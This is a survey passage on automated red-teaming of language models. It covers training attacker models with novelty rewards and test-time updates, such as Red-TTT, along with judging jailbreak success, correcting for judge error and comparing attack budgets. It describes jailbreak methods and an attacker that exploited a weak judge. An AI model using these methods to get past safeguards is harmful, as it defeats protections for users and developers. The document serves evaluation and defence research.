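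Repetition does no harm to someone who wants one forbidden answer. It is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know all the ways a model can fail, since a thousand versions of one trick reveal one weakness. A common remedy is to add a reward for novelty:

R(x) = s(x) + λ d(x)

Here s(x) is the success of attack x, d(x) is its difference from earlier attacks, and λ sets how much d(x) counts. d(x) can be defined as 1 minus the similarity between x and the most similar earlier attack. In the invented example below, attack A closely copies an earlier successful attack, B is less reliable but new, and C is entirely new but never works.

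| Attack | Success s | Novelty d | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.925 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.95** | 2.70 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | **3.00** |

Without the novelty term, training favours A. At λ = 0.5 it favours B, but after the attacker has used B many times, B's novelty falls and the attacker has to look for something else. At λ = 3 it favours C, which is useless. Training favours B only when λ is between about 0.46 and 2, and in real training nobody knows the right range in advance. Giving the novelty reward only for successful attacks would rule out C, but it would also leave the attacker with no reward for exploring before its first success.

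Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues used rewards of this type in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They measured novelty by overlap in wording with earlier attacks and by similarity in meaning to them, and added a reward for keeping the attacker's choices varied.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separates the variety of goals from the variety of methods. A language model first generates many varied goals, each with its own grading rule. The attacker then receives one goal at a time and is rewarded only for achieving that goal, so it can't fall back on an easier one. It makes several attempts in a row, each conditioned on the earlier ones, and earns more for a new attempt that differs from them in style. Comparing style makes sense because attempts at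 the same goal necessarily share a topic.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Most trained attackers learn from a classifier that recognises offensive or dangerous content. Such a classifier is little help to a tester who wants to know, for example, whether a model will leak private data through a web link. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues set out, at NVIDIA, to train an attacker that would accept any goal stated in plain language.

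A large model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training tasks. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 if the program could not extract an attack from its output.

On the goals used in training, average success rose from 33.89% to 85%. On new goals it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, and another version of the trained model reached 37.8%. A language model used the generated questions to judge success on the training goals, while fixed programs from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged success on the new ones. The drop from 85% to 29.35% therefore reflects both weaker attacks and a different way of measuring success. On some new goals the score was zero because the generated instructions had changed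 the goal into something the program did not check for.

This attacker received varied tasks from the start, but successful attacks from the best models trained with reinforcement learning were, on average, slightly less diverse than those from the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues then tried rewarding diversity. Some training runs produced attackers whose attacks were more varied and more successful on new goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

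Their early experiments also show how an attacker can exploit a weak judge. One garak program checks for malware by looking for any code in the reply, because no program can reliably tell malware from legitimate software. An attacker trained directly on this check learned to ask for an ordinary security script, and the check counted the target's harmless code as a success. Training on many goals with generated questions mostly prevented this, though people reading the attacks still found replies that were hard to classify.

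### Updating the attacker during the attack

A trained attacker normally stops learning once testing begins. Red-TTT (Hu et al., October 2026) keeps training the attacker on the behaviour it is trying to elicit. The name refers to test-time training, in which a model updates its weights while working on a single problem.

Red-TTT gives the attacker 120 attempts per behaviour, divided into rounds. After each round, the program scores the replies and adjusts the attacker's adapter, a small set of added weights, before the next round. It resets the adapter for every new behaviour and every new target. The tester must be able to change the attacker's weights, but needs only replies from the target.

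Red-TTT uses a graded reward because a judge that returns only 0 or 1 may give every attempt in a round a 0 on a hard behaviour, which would leave little to learn from. The reward combines a classifier's confidence that the reply carries out the behaviour, a rating of how specific and convincing the reply is, and a small credit for engaging with the request at all. The program lowers the rating if the prompt has drifted from the original request.

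The training rule also reflects the fact that one success is enough. Reinforcement learning commonly compares each attempt with the average of its group and encourages everything above it. Red-TTT gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / [exp(βr₁) + … + exp(βrₙ)] − 1/n

Training makes an attempt more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. For example, if four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.75, so the usual rule would encourage both the third and the fourth. With β = 2, Red-TTT's weights are −0.23, −0.23, −0.13 and +0.60, so only the fourth attempt becomes more likely. The program raises β from round to round, which lets the attacker explore at first and specialise later. It also keeps the best attempts from earlier rounds and trains the attacker on them again.

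Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker and gave every method 120 attempts per behaviour. The control drew 120 independent prompts from the same attacker without updating it. They call this control Best-of-N too, but here the attacker writes each prompt and the spelling isn't scrambled. Each figure below is an average over three attacker setups.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Independent prompts | Red-TTT |
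|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 13.8% | 14.7% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Red-TTT beat independent prompts by 9 to 23 percentage points in all 12 combinations of target and set-up, including those that started from an attacker other researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning. In the simplest set-up, against Llama 3, the unchanged attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT. The reward and the final score use the same classifier, which could favour Red-TTT, but a judge from another company ranked the methods in the same order.

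Red-TTT's improvement over independent prompts depends on its weighting rule and its stored attempts. In tests on Llama 3 with the simplest set-up, Red-TTT succeeded on 66% of behaviours and independent prompts on 49%. Red-TTT's success rate fell to 50% with the usual weighting rule and to 46% without the stored attempts. Hu and colleagues left out a diversity reward because it did not make the attempts within a group more varied.

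The low scores for PAIR and TAP are surprising, given that TAP scored 84% to 90% against versions of GPT-4 in its original evaluation. The attackers, targets and judges differ, and the older methods may have been poorly tuned, a problem that *Claudini* warns about. Still, the result suggests that feedback doesn't always help, since an attacker that misreads its failures can do worse than one that starts afresh each time.

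### Whether stronger models make stronger attackers

A more capable model should be a better prompted attacker, since the attacker has to reason about why it failed. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested this with more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The capability gap between the two predicted how often attacks on a given target would succeed. Attackers that scored higher on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that understanding people helps an attacker more than technical knowledge does.

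If this pattern holds, a tester who runs the same attacker model against each new generation of targets will see success rates fall as those targets become more capable, whether or not their safeguards have improved. But real attackers can switch to newer models.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) show in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that using one model to jailbreak another takes little expertise. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a single set of instructions. The models then planned and carried out attacks on nine target models in conversation, without further help. The success rate on 70 harmful requests was 97.14% across all pairings of attacker and target, though this overall figure is a poor guide to any particular pair.

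In Red-TTT, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model from 2026. Independent prompts from the small model succeeded on 47.2% of behaviours, and updating its weights raised this to 63.7%. Many attempts, or training during the attack, can evidently make up for much of a gap in capability.

The capability gap between attacker and target doesn't explain every difference between targets. A target's refusal training can matter more than its capability. PAIR did worse against Llama 3 (8B), which is about the same size as the attacker, than against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the earlier PAIR experiments, the attack succeeded on 48% of behaviours for GPT-4 but only 4% for Llama 2, a much weaker model.

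### Measuring variety and coverage

A developer with a thousand successful attacks needs to know how many different problems they represent. The usual approach converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity over all pairs. A low average indicates a varied set. Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity this way. REPRO does the same during its search and makes larger changes when the population becomes too uniform.

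Embeddings capture differences in topic and meaning, so comparing them detects simple rewording better than counting shared words. But two attacks that use the same trick to ask about different subjects can have very different embeddings, and two unrelated tricks for the same request can have similar ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that prompts can also differ in meaning and still share a structure, such as the same length with the request in the same place. REPRO therefore adds new prompts built on 15 different structures when the search gets stuck.

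Coverage is a separate measure, which asks how many kinds of failure the attacks have exposed. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of threat categories in which at least one attack scores above a threshold:

C = (categories with at least one hit) / (all categories)

One automated search had to reach a minimum level of both coverage and diversity. Against gpt-oss-20b, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across all six of the study's categories. With the same budget, human experts found 12 and an earlier automated method found 23.

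The formula gives a category full credit for a single hit. With six categories, 42 hits in one and one in each of the others give 100% coverage, the same as eight in every category. Twenty hits in each of two categories give only 33%. Coverage also depends on the list of categories, and a failure that fits none of them doesn't affect the score.

Neither measure shows whether two attacks exploit the same weakness, which a developer needs to know before repairing it. A more direct test would be to train the target to resist one group of attacks and then retry the others. If the others also stop working, the whole collection probably depended on one weakness, however varied the prompts looked.

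## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every success rate depends on a judge's verdicts, and studies define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, some require a real attempt at the task, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful aim. This is one reason Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always match the reported rates when they re-ran published attacks for an industry benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

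### Kinds of judge

The table lists the common kinds of judge, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | The reply | Success if no phrase from a list of refusals appears |
| Trained classifier | The request and the reply | A yes-or-no label or a harm score |
| Prompted language model | The request, the reply and a written rubric | A label or score, often with reasons |
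| Panel of models | The same material, given to each member | A vote or an average |
| Human expert | The request, the reply and a written standard | A rating |
| Execution check | What an agent did, such as the files it changed | Whether a specified event happened |

A keyword rule doesn't distinguish helpful answers from nonsense, so it usually counts too many successes, but it can also count too few. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that had no successes on any model under keyword matching but success rates of up to 43% under another judge. Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

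Trained classifiers tend to overcount successful attacks, while prompted models tend to undercount them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small open models, prompted with a short rubric, caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though about 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful. The people's verdicts gave a success rate of 45%. The judges' figures imply that the classifier would have given 53% and the prompted models 36%, 8% and 3%.

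Gao did not tune the rubric, and none of the prompted models had more than about 7 billion parameters. Stronger models do better. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt caught 75.9% of harmful replies, and 93.6% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that four published judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. When three of them mislabelled a reply, the fourth usually did too. Maple and colleagues instead use a staged system that detects refusals, decodes disguised text, and then gives separate scores for how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and how much it helps someone carry it out. The system still tends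 to flag safe replies, and a limitation in it meant they had to leave one of their twelve attacks out of the results.

Human experts also disagree. When nine reviewers labelled 40 replies for Maple and colleagues, agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component scores, so reviewers often reached the same verdict while differing about how a reply was harmful. Reading the reply can also change a grader's view of the request. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) has graders score the request before they see the reply. The paper comes from Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Graders then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm.

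An execution check avoids much of this disagreement, because a program can establish whether an agent deleted a file or sent a message. But it detects only the event it was written to detect, and such a rule can be badly wrong, as with the garak check that counted any code as malware. Some aspects of harm are also hard to check with a program, such as whether a phishing email is convincing.

Using a language model to read the agent's logs is a poor substitute. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their limits, Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with people on file reading but poorly on four other measures. The disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect people had found in agents handling customer transactions.

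### Empty jailbreaks

An empty jailbreak produces a reply that sounds willing but is of no use to the attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43%. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests. A person with internet access could answer each within an hour, so graders can tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing it is:

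score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that agrees to help but offers only generalities might rate 0 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness, which gives a score of 0.125, whereas a keyword rule would count it as a full success.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and seven earlier judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, using the median of five raters for each reply. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive average error means the judge overestimated success.

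| Judge | Average error | Average size of error | Match with people's ranking of attacks (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's prompted judge | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching inflated the scores and partly reversed the human ranking of the attacks, so a researcher using it could have picked the wrong attack as the best.

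### The jailbreak tax

An attack can make the model less capable, which is one reason for empty replies. Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model that has no safety training and would have answered without them. The attacks best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They define the tax as

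jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under attack) / baseline accuracy

Accuracy under attack is calculated only from the questions that the model answered. Since models don't normally refuse school mathematics, the researchers instructed or fine-tuned them to refuse it, or reworded problems about apples to be about bombs. They also wrote versions about unicorns and other strange but harmless subjects, and used a bomb problem only if the model could solve its harmless counterpart. This made it less likely that strange wording caused the errors.

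The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Some of this loss may come from altered questions, because PAIR rewrites requests. Other attacks reduced accuracy very little, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy was lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP obtained answers to over 99% of the reworded problems, yet attacks on this model reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

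Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but more recent evidence suggests that larger models do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Across the models, losses averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on attacks making a model's answers worse.

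### Checking whether the instructions would work

A convincing reply can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore propose that a jailbreak succeeds only if the reply meets four conditions:

- It is relevant to the harmful aim.
- Its facts are correct according to reliable evidence.
- Its steps are in a workable order.
- It is complete enough to advance the aim.

The SEAV evaluator uses a language model to split a reply into steps and check each one against web searches. It then shuffles the steps, infers which steps must come before others, and compares the result with the original order. Finally, the model combines the findings into a score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

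Wu and colleagues first tried SEAV on 154 replies from models that had chosen to give a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. A judge of validity should reject all of them. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5%, a simple prompted judge 57.8% and SEAV 42.2%. Nobody checked that each reply was false, so some acceptances may be correct. SEAV's result also depends heavily on the model and search tool it uses. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5 and switching to another search tool reduced its acceptance rate to 18.2%.

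One test of sensitivity to order rearranged the steps of 137 everyday how-to procedures. Among the procedures it had accepted in their original order, SEAV rejected 61.0% when the new order was unworkable and 9.6% when it was still valid. StrongREJECT rejected 1.5% of the unworkable versions and none of the valid ones. A prompted model with web search rejected 81.7% of the unworkable versions and 13.3% of the valid ones, so SEAV clearly improves on StrongREJECT here but not on every simpler method.

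The main test applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Share rejected by SEAV | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51% | 26 of 51 |
| WildGuardMix | 35% | 17 of 49 |
| GPTFuzz | 22% | 15 of 68 |
| JailbreakQR | 0% | 0 of 77 |

Across the four datasets, 187 of the 245 replies originally labelled successes still counted as successes under SEAV, a fall of 24%. Wu and colleagues attribute the JailbreakQR result to that dataset's better labels. No independent expert checked the replies on which SEAV and the original labels disagreed. However, on 262 replies with human labels, SEAV was right 91.6% of the time, about the same as StrongREJECT's 92.0%, so it is not simply stricter.

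Three annotators reviewed SEAV's work on 63 replies and found its step splitting, ordering checks and final scores correct in 93% to 98% of cases. A separate audit found that vague instructions could still pass, so SEAV enforces the completeness condition only loosely. It is also slow and fairly expensive, taking about nine hours and $200 per 1,000 replies.

Whether a wrong answer should count as a failed attack depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating how much real help an attacker could get should count it as one. But if a model gives false instructions for a biological weapon instead of refusing, its developer has still found a failed safeguard, and next time the instructions may be correct. Wu and colleagues therefore offer SEAV as a supplement to tests of refusal.

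### How judge errors distort a success rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures that it recognises. The rate it reports mixes real successes with false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

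true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 8% of replies as successful attacks, the true success rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 35 are real successes, and the judge correctly identifies about 32 of them. It also labels about 48 of the 965 failures as successes, so most of the 80 replies it labels as successes are actually failures.

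The same judge has a very different effect at other rates.

| True rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 3.5% | 8.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

False alarms distort low success rates most, because nearly every attack fails and each failure can be miscounted as a success. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfect defence would appear to fail 5% of the time, and a developer who cut the true success rate from 3.5% to 1% would see only a modest improvement.

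A small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate considerably. If specificity were 92% instead of 95%, the same 8% would imply a true rate of zero, and at 97% it would imply 5.7%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If people have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures to measure the judge, and the judge has scored 1,000 replies, the 95% interval around 3.5% runs from 0% to about 9%. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 narrows it to about 1% to 6%. Labelling more successes would hardly help at this rate, because almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate.

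Some judges are too inaccurate for the formula to correct their results. When sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable. The formula also fails when the judge finds nothing. In one batch studied in *Catching One in Five*, the judge found no defects where people found 23, and no value of sensitivity could have recovered them.

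Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. In the example, precision is 40%, so the reported 8% becomes 3.2%. However, precision depends on how common successes are. The same judge would have a precision of 95% on a sample in which half the replies were successes, and using that figure would give a "corrected" rate of 7.6%.

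### Attacks optimised against the judge

These corrections assume that the judge has the same error rate on the attack's replies as on the labelled sample. This assumption fails when the attack searches for replies that the judge will accept, because the search finds replies that the judge wrongly accepts as well as real failures of the model.

Even an attack that doesn't use the judge's scores to guide its search can produce a false success by making many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, and its errors are independent. If every reply is harmless, an attack that stops at the first flagged reply has a 63% chance of a false success within 1,000 attempts. A false success is almost certain within 10,000 attempts, the limit in the Best-of-N experiments. Real errors are not fully independent, so the true figures will differ. A strong defence makes the problem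 worse, because the search runs longer and produces more harmless replies that the judge could wrongly flag.

An attack that uses the judge's score as feedback can learn which features cause errors, and those features can have little to do with harm. Gao found that adding harmless text around a harmful reply reversed 57% to 100% of the prompted judges' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's.

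Schwinn and colleagues had people check 6,642 replies from five kinds of attack, all of which a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (about 22%) were harmful, although its printed percentages are reversed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Judge scores and human ratings did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed.

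Other published judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The sample left out everything StrongREJECT had classified as safe, including the easy refusals, so the result does not measure the judges' accuracy on all replies. It does show that a single flagged reply may be weak evidence of a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

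### Validating a judge

The labelled sample should come from the attacks being scored, since a judge that does well on ordinary replies may fail on the unusual ones that attacks produce. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and reported its error rates separately for each kind of threat and each model. Maple and colleagues used 859 labelled replies to choose and adjust their judges, but the sample contained no examples from two attacks they added later, so it can't show how well the judges handle those.

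Testers commonly report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and a person agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can mislead when successes are rare. If a judge and a person each flag two replies out of 100, but different ones, they agree on 96% of the replies. They would agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found kappa values near zero for this reason, despite high raw agreement. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, and the correction requires them.

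A judge that errs more on one attack than on another can create a false difference between them, so comparing attacks also requires checking for uneven errors. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this with 250 human-labelled replies from four experimental conditions, including extra borderline cases. The judge agreed with the human labels on only 80% of these replies, with a kappa of 0.594. Using human labels instead would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, but would not have changed the main comparisons.

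If the attack used a judge during its search, the final score should come from a different judge the attack never had access to. Hu and colleagues did this for Red-TTT and found the same ranking of methods, whereas REPRO's 100% rate came from the judge that had guided its search. A large drop under the second judge suggests that the attack exploited the first judge's errors. If the score doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the successes are real, because judges share many errors, so people should also read a sample of the replies that both judges accepted.

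## Attack success rates, budgets and fair comparison

Once the judge has labelled the replies, the tester has to turn the labels into a rate and report the budget behind it.

### Three rates with one name

Testers can count successes by attempt or by behaviour, and they can also report the share of behaviours on which a given technique succeeds. In this invented example, an attacker tries each of three techniques once on each of four behaviours.

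| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | success | success | failure | failure |
| Technique B | failure | failure | success | failure |
| Technique C | failure | success | failure | success |

Five of the twelve attempts succeed, a rate of 42%. For each behaviour, at least one technique succeeds, so the success rate by behaviour is 100%. The best single technique works on 50% of the behaviours. The 100% figure matters to an attacker who wants one forbidden answer and will try every technique, while the 50% figure matters to an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak.

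Most papers report the rate by behaviour, although, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out, the name suggests a share of attacks. With up to k attempts at each of n behaviours, the rate is

ASR@k = (behaviours with at least one success in k attempts) / n

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation, and "ASR" alone means ASR@1 in that paper. Many other papers use "ASR" alone for the best of dozens or thousands of attempts.

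### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try at a behaviour succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. But a benchmark averages over many behaviours, and the average doesn't show how p varies between them. The three targets below all have an average single-try success rate of 1%.

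| How the weakness is spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every behaviour falls 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| One behaviour in ten falls 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One behaviour in a hundred always falls, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the average single-try success rate is p, the rate after k independent tries must lie between p (the bottom row) and 1 − (1 − p)^k (the top row). The two targets also need different repairs. A developer could fix the target in the bottom row by teaching it to refuse one more kind of request, but the target in the top row occasionally complies with every kind.

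*Comparison requires valid measurement* found a similar contrast in Llama 2. It tested 100 harmful requests under 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which 49 tries were enough to exploit.

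Best-of-N, the attack that randomly alters a request's spelling and capitalisation, produced the best-known curve of this kind. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed only 100 altered versions to succeed on 41% of behaviours, just over half of the 78% they reached with 10,000. They read every reply that their judge flagged, so false alarms should not explain the rise. For many models the curve was close to a power law:

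−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, but it tended to underestimate the rate for the most vulnerable models.

A power law is surprising because the formula for a single behaviour implies that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference using the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Each behaviour followed the exponential formula, but the average success rate rose more slowly because a few behaviours had tiny success probabilities and took far more attempts than the rest. Llama 3 (8B) had no such behaviours. The attack succeeded on all of them within the limit,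 and the model's curve rose faster than a power law. The shape of a curve therefore depends heavily on the hardest behaviours in the benchmark, and a different list of behaviours could give the same model a different curve.

Feng and colleagues used this idea to forecast large attacks from small ones. They assume that success probabilities vary between behaviours according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a tester has measured the rate at n tries, the forecast for N tries is

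ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each behaviour. A small α means that many behaviours are very hard, so success grows slowly. If attacks succeed on 40% of behaviours within 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 70% when α is 0.3 but 52% when α is 0.1. In the reported experiments, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were wrong by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

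*Escaping Alignment* argues that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. Its statistical model predicts that the share of unbroken behaviours eventually falls faster than any fixed power law, so extrapolating from a small test could understate the risk. The statistical model was fitted to at most 100 variations of each request and used to predict results for 10,000. The tests covered five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added noise to the language model's internal representation of the request instead of changing the request's spelling.

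The same paper separately counts how many variations of a request the attacker sends and how many replies the attacker collects for each, which are usually combined as "tries". Best-of-N normally collects one reply per variation, but *Escaping Alignment* finds that collecting several can save computation. None of these formulas covers attacks such as PAIR or GCG, whose tries are not independent because they use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones.

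Curves for different attacks can also cross. Against GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that random alterations did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on a single try but better by the fifteenth. Someone who chose between them by single-try success rate would pick the weaker attack for a budget of 15 tries.

### What a try costs

One try can be a single message or one that another model spent several minutes writing. Researchers measure budgets in four main units, each of which leaves something out.

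| Unit | Why it is useful | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | The target's operator can count and limit them | Work by the attacker model and judge, and any search on a different model |
| Computation | It doesn't depend on the hardware | Human effort and limits on access |
| Time | It shows whether a test can finish before a release | Hardware, and how many searches run at once |
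| Money | It is what an attacker has to find | Changes in prices, and free or stolen access |

Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna: DeepInception, which puts the request into a fixed fictional template, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one reply, while the rewriting attack had 64% with up to 25 replies. When each attack could use at most five replies, DeepInception's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%.

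The number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also went from five separate searches to one. The new limit also didn't equalize compute, because rewriting uses additional model calls to reword requests and check for refusals, which aren't included in the count of replies.

Boreiko and colleagues avoid that problem by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and plotting success against that count. They replaced BEAST's one-minute limit because a faster machine does more computation in a minute. Without a perplexity filter, PRS succeeded on an average of 89% of behaviours across ten open models, compared with 28% for GCG, 22% for AutoDAN, 13% for PAIR and 10% for BEAST. PRS also needed the least computation. However, PRS depends on a template that people wrote by hand, and the operation count leaves out their work. Each attack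 also kept its own stopping rule, so the attacks did not all use their full budgets.

Attack budgets are easier for an outsider to interpret when they are given in money. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 running Best-of-N with up to 100 tries on GPT-4o, and succeeded on 50% of behaviours. The research organisation FAR.AI now ranks safeguards by what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. When a safeguard holds, the amount the testers spent is only a lower bound on the cost of breaking it.

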